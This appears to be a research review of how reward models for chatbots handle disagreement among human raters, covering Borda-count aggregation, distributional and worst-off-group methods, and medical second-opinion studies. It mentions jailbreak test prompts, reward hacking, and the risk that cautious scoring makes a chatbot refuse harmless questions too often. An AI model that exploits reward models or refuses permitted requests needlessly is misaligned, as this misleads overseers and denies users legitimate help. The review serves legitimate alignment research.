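| B: withholds it, gives a crisis line | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
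| C: refuses | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B and A to C, but B has the highest average win rate because every rater prefers it to C, the bare refusal. The scores that best fit these votes are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

Without Response C, A would win. A different third response, one that stated the dose without warning about liver damage, would also have helped A. Whoever chooses the responses can therefore change the chatbot's policy on overdoses without changing anyone's opinion. With only two responses per prompt, as in HelpSteer2, the Borda count for a single prompt is the same as the majority vote, but the reward model still combines what it learns from different prompts.

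A vote also doesn't record how much is at stake for the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This saves most users a little time but could leave poorer students unable to pay for college.

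Suppose 80% of students are well off and lose one point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten points. Mentioning the grant then adds an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per student. But 80% of students prefer the answer without it, so the Bradley-Terry score for mentioning the grant is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out. If the students had rated the value of each answer accurately on a common scale, a model trained to predict those ratings would learn the average and give the answer that mentions the grant a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal which response has the higher average value, however many the developer collects.

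On the paracetamol question, a rater who fears a death has one vote, and so does a rater who finds the crisis line patronising.

The same researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to test how combining conflicting labels affects reward models. Raters had judged half of its comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

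The combined model was better at judging helpfulness. It picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts 68.2% of the time, while the harmlessness model did no better than chance. The conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions, not from people disagreeing under the same instructions, but the result is still evidence that a single score can trade safety against helpfulness in a way that nobody chose.

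### Confidence on divided pairs

*Diverging Preferences* tested whether reward models are less confident about cases where raters disagree. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One version learned from aggregated labels and another from every rater's label. The researchers then measured the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 0.5.

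| Test pairs | MultiPref, aggregated | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, aggregated | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

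On MultiPref, the model trained on aggregated labels was slightly more confident about pairs that raters disagreed on than about pairs they agreed on, and most confident where raters had strong opposing preferences. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly less confident about pairs that raters disagreed on. Training on all labels lowered confidence everywhere but barely widened the difference in confidence between the two kinds of pairs.

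These models did have lower confidence on ties. One explanation is that the score gap reflects how noticeably two responses differ. Raters tend to call similar responses a tie, but when the difference is striking, they may all prefer the same one or be divided, and the gap is about the same in both cases.

Using a small gap as a warning of divergence would therefore have failed. The AUROC for separating strongly divided pairs from agreed ones was between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. Size doesn't explain the failure, because a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored only 0.400 on MultiPref. (Models that output a range of scores did better on the same test.)

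The test sets were small, with 178 diverging pairs from MultiPref and 147 from HelpSteer2, so the small differences between rows may be due to chance. Most of the disagreements were also about length and format. The result is a reason for developers not to rely on score gaps to find contested cases, but it doesn't show how often a confident reward model is dangerous.

### The case for aggregating

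Much of what aggregation removes is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response only 68% of the time. They were consistent 74% of the time when they had originally found one response much better, and 59% when they had found it slightly better.

A rater who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would give the same answer twice 68% of the time. Three such raters will split 2–1 about half the time even though they share a favourite. Their majority vote will match that favourite 90% of the time, compared with 80% for each rater alone. A developer who treated every 2–1 vote as a contested case would mostly be responding to random variation.

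Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that standard Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average value, as a developer would want, if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Passing moods might meet this condition, but a contested case doesn't, because the variation is concentrated on particular responses.

Careful filtering seems to help reward models as well. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 and on its predecessor, HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 88.8% with HelpSteer2 and 66.1% with HelpSteer. On the safety questions, it was 92.8% with HelpSteer2 and 56.8% with HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and better responses, so the improvement can't be attributed to filtering alone. Every RewardBench question has one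 designated right answer, so overconfidence about a contested case can't lower a model's score.

Averages can also preserve how strongly people feel. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on only the direction of each preference, and others with a loss that also used its average strength. Accuracy on the safety questions was 90.5% without the strength data and 93.2% or 94.6% with it, depending on the formula. Most of that advantage disappeared when the models started from one already trained to predict helpfulness scores. The three accuracies then ranged from 93.7% to 94.3%.

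Preference strength is a poor substitute for rater disagreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether another rater is more likely to agree with strong preferences in HelpSteer3 than with weak ones. Agreement was 100% for strong preferences, only 3.65 percentage points higher than for weak ones. NVIDIA's filter probably guaranteed the 100%, because if two retained ratings are both 2, a third within two points of them can't be negative.

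Cost is another argument for collecting only one rating per pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts human comparisons at $2 to $5 each. If that is the price of one rating, three ratings for each of 100,000 pairs would cost $600,000 to $1.5 million, and ten would cost $2 million to $5 million. For the same money, a developer could cover many more topics with one rating each. But a developer could also save repeated ratings for sensitive topics and skip them for questions about recipes. Ten ratings for each of 2,000 pairs about medicines, self-harm and weapons would cost $40,000 to $100,000.

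Finally, a company has to choose one policy for its product, and it can't satisfy every rater. Giving more weight to people with strong feelings isn't obviously better than a vote, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the company can still keep a record of the dissent after it decides, as courts do.

### Written rules and AI feedback

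Companies increasingly settle such questions with written rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. OpenAI also measures how well its models follow the spec, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Once a rule settles whether the chatbot may repeat the limit printed on a packet, the training labels no longer contain the raters' disagreement about it.

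*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for gathering public preferences on an online platform, turning them into written principles and training a model to follow them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise for the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts, and an AI model ranked the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI based its changes to the Spec on preferences shared across the group. It acknowledged that no single default will satisfy everyone where participants disagree, and left those disagreements to future research.

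To find possible changes, OpenAI had a researcher read the feedback and also used an automated process. In one conversation, the researcher worked out that participants would want the chatbot to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this. The paracetamol message contains such signs, since the sender mentions an awful week and a dose that isn't working.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release, preserves more of the disagreement. It contains about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The shorter version keeps at most four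 compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt and omits both of these. The team acknowledges that the shorter version often reflects the group's dominant views.

OpenAI also turned the criteria into a single score for each response. The score matched individuals' choices a little over 60% of the time and the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. To combine the rankings, the team averaged each response's position, which is a form of Borda count. Hitzig and colleagues warn that when preferences are split, any single score reflects a particular compromise. They present the dataset mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis and don't describe it as part of ChatGPT's training.

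AI feedback removes the disagreement at an earlier stage, because a single AI judge gives only one opinion on each pair. The judge in *Diverging Preferences* picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. Where raters had disagreed and only one response complied with the request, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Training a chatbot with this judge would therefore push it towards complying in cases where people disagreed about doing so. Different instructions to the judge might change that, but the developer would first have to know about the disagreement.

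UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with about 64,000 prompts, relies on AI feedback. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how the dataset's pairs were made. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In the "binarized" version, the highest-scoring response became "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, became "rejected".

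*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 analysis, re-scored 500 random pairs from that version with three other scoring models. Two general reward models agreed with the original labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. The analysis concludes that the labels are consistent with one trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal measure of quality.

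The safety result is only weak evidence that the labels favor less safe responses. Random prompts mostly have little to do with safety, so a safety scorer has little basis for judging many of them, and 45.2% of 500 pairs is compatible with a true rate of almost 50%. The labels look nearly unrelated to safety, which would still be a problem for a developer who assumed that "chosen" meant "safe".

The binarized version is still in use. *MAPES* (November 2026) keeps only pairs whose overall scores favour the chosen response, then files each pair under the quality on which that response leads by the most. If the chosen response is much more helpful but slightly less honest, *MAPES* files the pair under helpfulness, regardless of the difference in honesty.

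### What remains undisclosed

NVIDIA's papers let outsiders work out what happened when raters disagreed, and the company later released the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those for pairs it had excluded. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* and *CoVal* describe how the company studied public preferences, but neither reports how many people judge each pair in ChatGPT's training data or what happens when they disagree. Wang and colleagues complained in 2024 that Meta had similarly disclosed only that Llama 2 used more than a million comparisons.

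A company could help outsiders judge how much information about rater disagreement is lost by publishing three figures for safety-related prompts: the number of raters per pair, the share of pairs removed for disagreement, and the share of remaining labels that were not unanimous. It could do this without releasing any conversations. If it had removed many of the pairs that divided raters, its reward model would have learned less from human judgments about the most disputed prompts than about the others.

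## Reward models that represent disagreement

A standard reward model gives each response one score, which can be the same for a response that every rater finds passable and one that half admire and half think dangerous. Several research groups have therefore built reward models that output a range of scores for each response. The range should be wide where raters would rate the response differently.

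### A mean and a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023 and called it distributional preference learning. They had proved that ordinary training combines conflicting views by Borda count, and they wanted a model that would show where people disagree.

In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ (a standard deviation) for each response. It treats the value that a random rater puts on Response A as a draw from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and the value of Response B as an independent draw from B's curve. The rater prefers A when A's value minus B's value is above zero. This difference also follows a bell curve. Its mean is μ_A − μ_B and its variance is the sum of the two variances, so

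P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training adjusts the means and spreads to minimise −ln P, averaged over the choices that raters made.

On the paracetamol question, Response A states the maximum dose and Response C is a bare refusal. Suppose the developer adds Response D, which tells the user to follow the packet and ask a pharmacist about stronger pain relief. Nearly everyone thinks D is fairly good, while opinions of A range from excellent to dangerous.

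| Response | Mean | Spread | Share preferring it to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: states the dose | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| D: refers to the packet and a pharmacist | 1 | 0.5 | 92% |
| C: refuses | 0 | 0.5 | – |

A and D have equal means, so raters split 50–50 between them, and we can't infer either spread from that vote alone. The comparisons with C, the refusal, provide information about the spreads, because 92% of raters prefer D to C but only 69% prefer A to C. A single-score model can't fit all three results. If it matched the 69% and the 92%, it would predict that 84% of raters prefer D to A.

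Comparisons still don't determine the scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and spread by ten changes none of the predicted probabilities, so a spread of 2 has no meaning by itself. They prove that two yes-or-no labels per response, one for each of two quality thresholds, are enough to determine the mean and spread. If the thresholds are 0 ("acceptable") and 1 ("good"), 69% of raters would call A acceptable and 50% would call it good. For D, the figures would be 98% and 50%. The two percentages for each response give two equations, which can be solved for its mean and spread.

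Fang and colleagues took these extra labels from another reward model and from AI judges, not from people. The labels raised the RewardBench accuracy of a small model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Some of that gain may come from the stronger models' knowledge. A developer who wanted the spread to reflect people's views would have to ask human raters the two questions.

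### Ten possible scores and a measure of hidden influences

A bell curve has one peak, so it describes mild variation around a shared view better than it describes two opposed camps. Siththaranjan and colleagues' categorical version instead assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, so a response can have half its probability at 0 and half at 1. To predict how likely a rater is to prefer response A to response B, the model sums the probabilities of all the score pairs in which A scores higher, then adds half the probability of a tie.

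This flexibility made training less stable, so the researchers added a small bonus for spreading probability over many scores. Some of the spread in the categorical model therefore comes from the training method, not from the raters.

Both versions yield a measure of how much hidden influences matter across a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response).

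If the means have a variance of 3 across responses, and the variance within each response averages 1, r² is 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the share of variation that the text of the prompt and response doesn't explain. Since r² is a ratio, the arbitrary scale doesn't affect it.

The researchers tested the measure on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. Both models gave a lower r² for the combined data, a sign of missing information, although neither was given the instruction each rater had followed. The two models' figures for the same labels differ so much that r² is useful mainly for comparing datasets using the same model.

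A low r² also doesn't show why ratings vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both random slips and differences in values as hidden context, so the measure combines rater error with human label variation.

### Disagreement among raters and lack of data

The spread in these models reflects disagreement among raters, not uncertainty from having too few ratings. If a developer collected a million more ratings of Response A, its spread would stay near 2.

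Other methods deal with the lack of data. A common one is to train an ensemble of reward models and see where their scores differ. Developers use it against reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and they lower the reward wherever the ensemble is unsure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are limits or approximations of one formula,

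adjusted reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score and β sets the degree of caution. A large β gives the ordinary mean, and as β approaches zero the result approaches the lowest score. If eight models score a response at 2 and two score it at −2, the mean is 1.2, but with β = 1 the adjusted reward is −0.46.

The arithmetic would be identical if the ten scores came from ten raters, but the remedy would differ. More data may resolve a disagreement among ten reward models about an obscure drug, but it won't resolve one among ten careful raters about the paracetamol answer. An ensemble can also miss a contested case, because with enough data all ten models could predict the same 50–50 split among raters.

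The two kinds of caution are easy to confuse because both lower a score for uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a penalty that discourages a chatbot from giving responses whose reward scores are uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows for raters who differ, but its cautious score is a lower bound on an estimate, and the effect of that caution shrinks as ratings accumulate. Neither penalty is designed to find questions that divide people.

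### Finding the pairs that divide raters

*Diverging Preferences*, which found that small score gaps don't reveal the pairs that divide raters, also presents its own distributional models, which change the 2023 method in three ways.

It trained on every rater's answer, including ties, so the model had to predict the share of raters who gave each answer.

It also used the strength of each preference. If a rater's values for two responses differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts a tie. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. These cut-offs fix the scale of the values. They also separate indifference from conflict, which can both produce a 50–50 vote. When the means are equal and the difference has a spread of 0.5, 68% of raters should call a tie and almost none should have a significant preference. When the spread is 2, only 20%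 should call a tie and 45% should have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses.

The third change allows for correlated scores. A rater who dislikes one answer that states the dose will probably dislike another, so the two values aren't independent draws. The spread of the difference becomes

√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B),

where ρ is the correlation, which the team estimated from the share of raters who called a tie. If both responses have a spread of 2, the difference has a spread of 2.83 with no correlation and 0.89 with a correlation of 0.9. Two responses can therefore each divide raters without dividing them about which of the two is better.

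For HelpSteer2, the team also trained a model to predict the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5, and measured how divisive a response was by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance, 2023 method | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
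| Mean and variance, revised | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Five-score model | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

AUROC here measures how well a model distinguishes pairs on which raters strongly disagreed from pairs on which they agreed, and accuracy measures how often the model picks the response a rater preferred. The revised model detects strong disagreement better than the 2023 method and is as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model.

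It is still a weak detector. Even with the best AUROC in the table, 0.648, the model would score a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair only about 65% of the time. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the divided pairs would mean flagging 77% of the agreed ones too. A stricter threshold that flags 20% of the agreed pairs would catch 38% of the divided ones. Among 1,000 pairs of which 150 are divided, that threshold would produce 57 correct flags and 170 false alarms. Also, most of the disagreements in these datasets concern length and format, so the figures don't show how well a model would find disputes about danger.

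Newer work has not clearly improved on this. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapted a technique from image generation. Its model refines random noise into a score, and repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores that can form any number of peaks. In a comparison with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, the scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within a point of one another. Used as a yes-or-no test for polarised responses, this clustering has an AUROC of about 0.63.

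*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual variance on three datasets, in line with the 0.47 that Davani and colleagues found for hate speech. It also suggests that predicting the full range of ratings works better than predicting the variance directly, since direct prediction can make a model fit noise. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the same idea to AI judges, training them to predict the distribution of human verdicts instead of giving one verdict.

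A shortage of examples may be part of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues note that raters in MultiPref agreed completely about harmlessness in 87% of cases, so the dataset contains few disputes about harm for a model to learn from.

### Ranking responses by a low quantile

A developer can also use the spread to make training more cautious. Risk-averse scoring ranks responses by a low quantile of their scores instead of the mean. The 0.01 quantile is the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below, and for a bell curve it equals μ − 2.33σ. In the paracetamol example, this quantile is −0.16 for D, −1.16 for C and −3.65 for A. The answer that refers the user to a pharmacist ranks above the one that states the dose, although their means are equal.

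Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on their jailbreak prompts. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on the combined HH-RLHF data. At first the conflict between the two instructions hardly showed, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and a model could learn to judge those by harm and the rest by helpfulness. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

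The test set had 187 pairs of existing responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe response and one harmful one. In one pair, the user asked for an encyclopaedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The reward model with standard training gave the harmful article a higher score than the refusal. The mean-and-variance model also gave the article a higher mean, but with a wider spread, so the article's low quantile fell below the refusal's.

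| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring responses by a low quantile of the categorical model's distribution cut the harmful choices from 47 pairs to 25. Helpfulness accuracy fell by two percentage points, but this came from switching to the categorical model, not from using the quantile. The mean-and-variance model's improvement, from 47 pairs to 38, is small enough to be chance. Both distributional models did worse than standard training when they ranked responses by mean score. Representing the disagreement made the scores safer only when the researchers also chose a cautious way to use it.

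The result is limited evidence about RLHF for two further reasons. The researchers scored ready-made responses and didn't train a chatbot on any of these reward models. More importantly, the conflict was between two labelling instructions, not between people following the same one. Half of the labels came from an instruction to look for harm, so every kind of harmful response had many consistent labels against it. When people disagree under one instruction, those who see a danger may be one in ten, and their low ratings are mixed with low ratings from people who dislike bullet points. A low quantile penalises both the dangerous responses and the bulleted ones. The test therefore doesn't show that disagreement between people would work the same way.

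Assuming a bell curve can also give the wrong value for the far tail. Suppose raters of Response A fall into two equal camps, one valuing it at 3 and the other at −1. The mean is still 1 and the spread is still 2, so the formula still gives −3.65, even though nobody values A below −1. Using −1 instead would rank A slightly above the refusal rather than far below it.

Tests on newer models give modest support to cautious scoring. Fang and colleagues had reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B pick the best of several responses, and lower quantiles led to better picks. But another reward model judged the picks, and the test measured general quality, not safety. When the researchers trained chatbots with reinforcement learning, the plain mean-and-variance model soon led to reward hacking, while the version with extra labels did not.

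### Pareto-optimal sets and worst-off groups

Distributional models describe each response separately, so they don't record whether the raters who dislike one response also dislike another. In a conversation with two disputed answers, one group of raters might object to both, or one group might object to the first answer and another group to the second. The ratings can have the same means and spreads in both cases, though the first case is much worse for one group.

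Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, keep a set of complete reward models that together should cover the views of different groups. They look for models that are Pareto-optimal, meaning roughly that no other model matches all the same labels and at least one more. The method starts with many random candidates and puts the raters' labels in a random order. It discards every candidate that gets the first label wrong, then every remaining one that gets the second wrong, and so on until one is left. If all the remaining candidates get a label wrong, the method skips that label. After each selection, it reshuffles the labels and selects again, until it has a full set. It then makes small random changes to the candidates and repeats the process.

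Each shuffle keeps the candidates that agree with its first label, whether that label came from someone who wants the paracetamol dose stated or from someone worried about an overdose. After many shuffles, the set should contain both candidates that favour stating the dose and candidates that oppose it, and the developer does not need to know which rater belongs to which group.

The researchers repeated the jailbreak test with the same kind of data. The harmful response ranked higher in 17.6% of pairs when they used the average of the set, and in 15.0% when they used the 10th percentile. Helpfulness accuracy was 66.1% and 65.7%, respectively. The categorical model's 13.4% is only three pairs better than 15.0%, so the two methods are about equally good on this test. Without any cautious ranking, the Pareto method did better. It could also adapt an existing reward model in under an hour on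 one graphics processor.

However, the paper proves only that each group's best model is Pareto-optimal, not that the method finds it, and the proof assumes that the labels contain no errors. Real raters sometimes change their answer when they repeat a comparison. A label that comes first in a shuffle can eliminate good candidates, even if the rater chose it carelessly.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also uses a set of reward models, but aims to make their split match the split among raters. If 70% of raters prefer A, models with about 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. The paper proves that a fairly small set can do this, with a size that grows in proportion to 1/ε for an allowed error of ε. A developer could then see how much raters disagree from how the models split.

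Unlike either kind of set, worst-off-group methods determine what the chatbot should do. The best known is MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes it, the developer trains a reward model for each group and then trains the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) gives the motive, arguing that an averaged objective disadvantages minority groups before deployment.

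Suppose people with chronic pain score stating the dose at 9 out of 10, withholding it at 3 and the pharmacist answer at 6, while crisis-line workers score the same answers at 2, 8 and 6. If four in five raters have chronic pain and the rest are crisis-line workers, stating the dose has the highest average, 7.6. The worst-off rule selects the pharmacist answer because its lowest score from either group is 6, compared with 2 for stating the dose and 3 for withholding it.

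The rule ignores the size of each group, so it protects small groups but also gives them a veto. If a group made up of one rater in 20 scores everything except a refusal at 0, and the other groups score a refusal at 1, the rule chooses the refusal. The result also depends on how each group's scores are scaled. Adding five points to all of one group's scores wouldn't change any comparison that its reward model predicts, but it could change which group counts as worst off. Reward models trained only on comparisons therefore need a common scale, which somebody has to choose.

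*SharedRep-RLHF* observes that groups often have values in common, and lets their reward models share what they learn. It calls MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for treating diverse preferences fairly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is more cautious, noting that such methods make the aggregation rule more explicit but that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

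### The risk of needless refusals

Low-quantile scoring could make a chatbot refuse too often. In the paracetamol example, it selects the pharmacist answer if the chatbot produces that answer. If the only candidates are stating the dose and refusing, it selects the refusal, which scores −1.16 against −3.65 for the dose, although 69% of raters prefer the dose. The refusal would score higher at any quantile below about the 25th percentile, because nearly all raters agree that it is mediocre. Penalising disagreement favours responses that nobody strongly objects to, including many bland refusals.

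There seems to be no published test of whether low-quantile training has this effect. The helpfulness accuracy in the 2023 test measures how well a reward model ranks two responses to an ordinary request, not how often a trained chatbot would decline one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tried Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, an older method that produces a set of reward models. Ranking by its 10th percentile cut helpfulness accuracy from 67.5% to 50.4%, which is chance, and barely reduced harmful choices, from 28.3% to 27.8%. Cautious ranking can therefore greatly reduce helpfulness accuracy and prevent almost no harmful choices if the set of scores poorly describes what raters think.

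Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, acknowledge that too much caution can reduce helpfulness, and train a chatbot whose caution an operator can adjust after training. Their method improves the average reward of the worst responses the chatbot might give to each prompt, for example the worst 5%. But the reward is still a single score, so the method does nothing about a response that divides raters but scores well on average. The adjustable setting could still be useful with low-quantile scores, since a medical service and a creative-writing tool need different amounts of caution.

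To test this directly, a developer would train two chatbots with the same distributional reward model, one on the mean reward and one on a low quantile. The developer would then count how often each chatbot refuses harmless questions about medicines, weapons and self-harm, and how often each complies with dangerous ones.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the spread can also be used to choose which decisions a reward model should skip. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean, a much milder penalty than the 0.01 quantile, improved the choice of the best response by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. When the model instead skipped the 30% of decisions where its scores were least certain, its accuracy at picking the less harmful of two responses rose from 74.0% to 78.5% on the rest. Some of that gain may not depend on the spread, because a single-score model could also skip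 its closest calls. Skipping also leaves 30% of the decisions for someone else to make.

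## Second opinions in medicine

Doctors have passed uncertain cases to colleagues for decades. *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients* (Garcia, Spruill and colleagues, 2018) traces second-opinion programmes to surgery in the 1970s. Researchers have since measured how often a second opinion improves a diagnosis.

In most of these systems, one doctor reads the case, and a rule (the trigger) determines whether a second doctor reads it too. If the two disagree, a third doctor decides, or the doctors discuss the case until they agree. Screening programmes call this step arbitration or consensus, and it corresponds to adjudication in rating projects. European breast screening generally uses no trigger and has two people read every mammogram, while a single reader is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

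The same paper reports that readers who can't see each other's verdicts find more cancers, but also call back more women for tests, than readers who can. Arbitration then reduces the callbacks while missing few cancers. Even so, British reporting systems let the second reader look up the first reader's opinion.

### Choosing which cases get a second reader

*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) compared ten ways of using second opinions on skin biopsies that might show melanoma. In the study, 187 US pathologists each examined 48 of 240 biopsies and sorted them into five categories, from a harmless mole that needs no treatment to a thick invasive melanoma. Three experienced pathologists, who also co-wrote the paper, had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every biopsy. A diagnosis counted as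 wrong if it fell in a different category from the reference.

The researchers in the study simulated second opinions. They took every ordered set of three people who had examined the same biopsy, 11.6 million sets in all, and treated them as first, second and third readers. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis was final. If they disagreed, the third reader's diagnosis was added and the majority diagnosis became final. If all three differed, the middle category became final.

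| First reader | Second opinion | Too severe | Too mild | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pathologist | None | 6.3% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| Any pathologist | Every biopsy | 3.1% | 41.7% | 44.8% |
| Any pathologist | If the first diagnosis is thick invasive melanoma | 4.7% | 43.3% | 48.0% |
| Any pathologist | If it is any invasive melanoma | 3.8% | 44.7% | 48.5% |
| Any pathologist | If it is any melanoma | 3.7% | 44.8% | 48.5% |
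| Any pathologist | If the first reader wants one | 4.3% | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| Any pathologist | If the first reader wants one or the laboratory requires it | 3.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Generalist | None | 6.1% | 46.7% | 52.8% |
| Generalist | Every biopsy, from generalists | 2.9% | 47.1% | 50.1% |
| Generalist | Every biopsy, from a generalist, with a specialist as third reader | 3.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% |
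| Generalist | Every biopsy, from specialists | 3.3% | 37.4% | 40.7% |
| Specialist | None | 6.5% | 34.0% | 40.5% |
| Specialist | Every biopsy, from specialists | 3.8% | 33.0% | 36.7% |

Second opinions on every biopsy reduced wrong diagnoses by only about three percentage points. Over-diagnosis fell by half, but under-diagnosis did not change. Most of this follows from how majority votes work. If each of three readers independently has a 10% chance of calling a biopsy too severe, at least two will do so 3% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of calling it too mild, at least two will do so 65% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors that few readers make, but increases errors that most readers make. For moderately abnormal moles, 62.8% of single diagnoses were too mild, and second opinions raised the figure to 65.8%.

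Second opinions triggered by a severe first diagnosis brought no overall improvement. When a second reader sees only the biopsies that the first reader called thick melanoma, the top category, the diagnosis can stay the same or become milder but not more severe, so over-diagnosis falls and under-diagnosis rises. Nobody rechecks the melanomas that the first reader missed. Yet laboratories tend to use this kind of rule. Pathologists reported that their laboratory's policy would require a second opinion for 10.5% of the biopsies they called benign and 47.8% of those they called thick melanoma.

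Asking the first pathologist whether they wanted a second opinion worked much better. They wanted one on 43.4% of biopsies, most often for severely abnormal moles and least often for benign ones. Getting second opinions on only those biopsies achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from getting them on every biopsy. It also took fewer than 1.9 readings per biopsy, compared with about 2.45 when every biopsy had a second reader and every disagreement went to a third.

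Training mattered more than the number of opinions. A single specialist was wrong 40.5% of the time, about as often as a generalist backed by two specialists and much less often than three generalists together.

The error rates are high partly because the researchers included additional difficult biopsies. They also depend on the reference panel. Piepkorn and colleagues explain that the features pathologists examine, such as size and symmetry, vary continuously with no natural break points, so each pathologist has to decide how much abnormality is enough. When four in ten diagnoses are milder than the panel's, some of the difference may come from pathologists using different thresholds rather than missing abnormalities.

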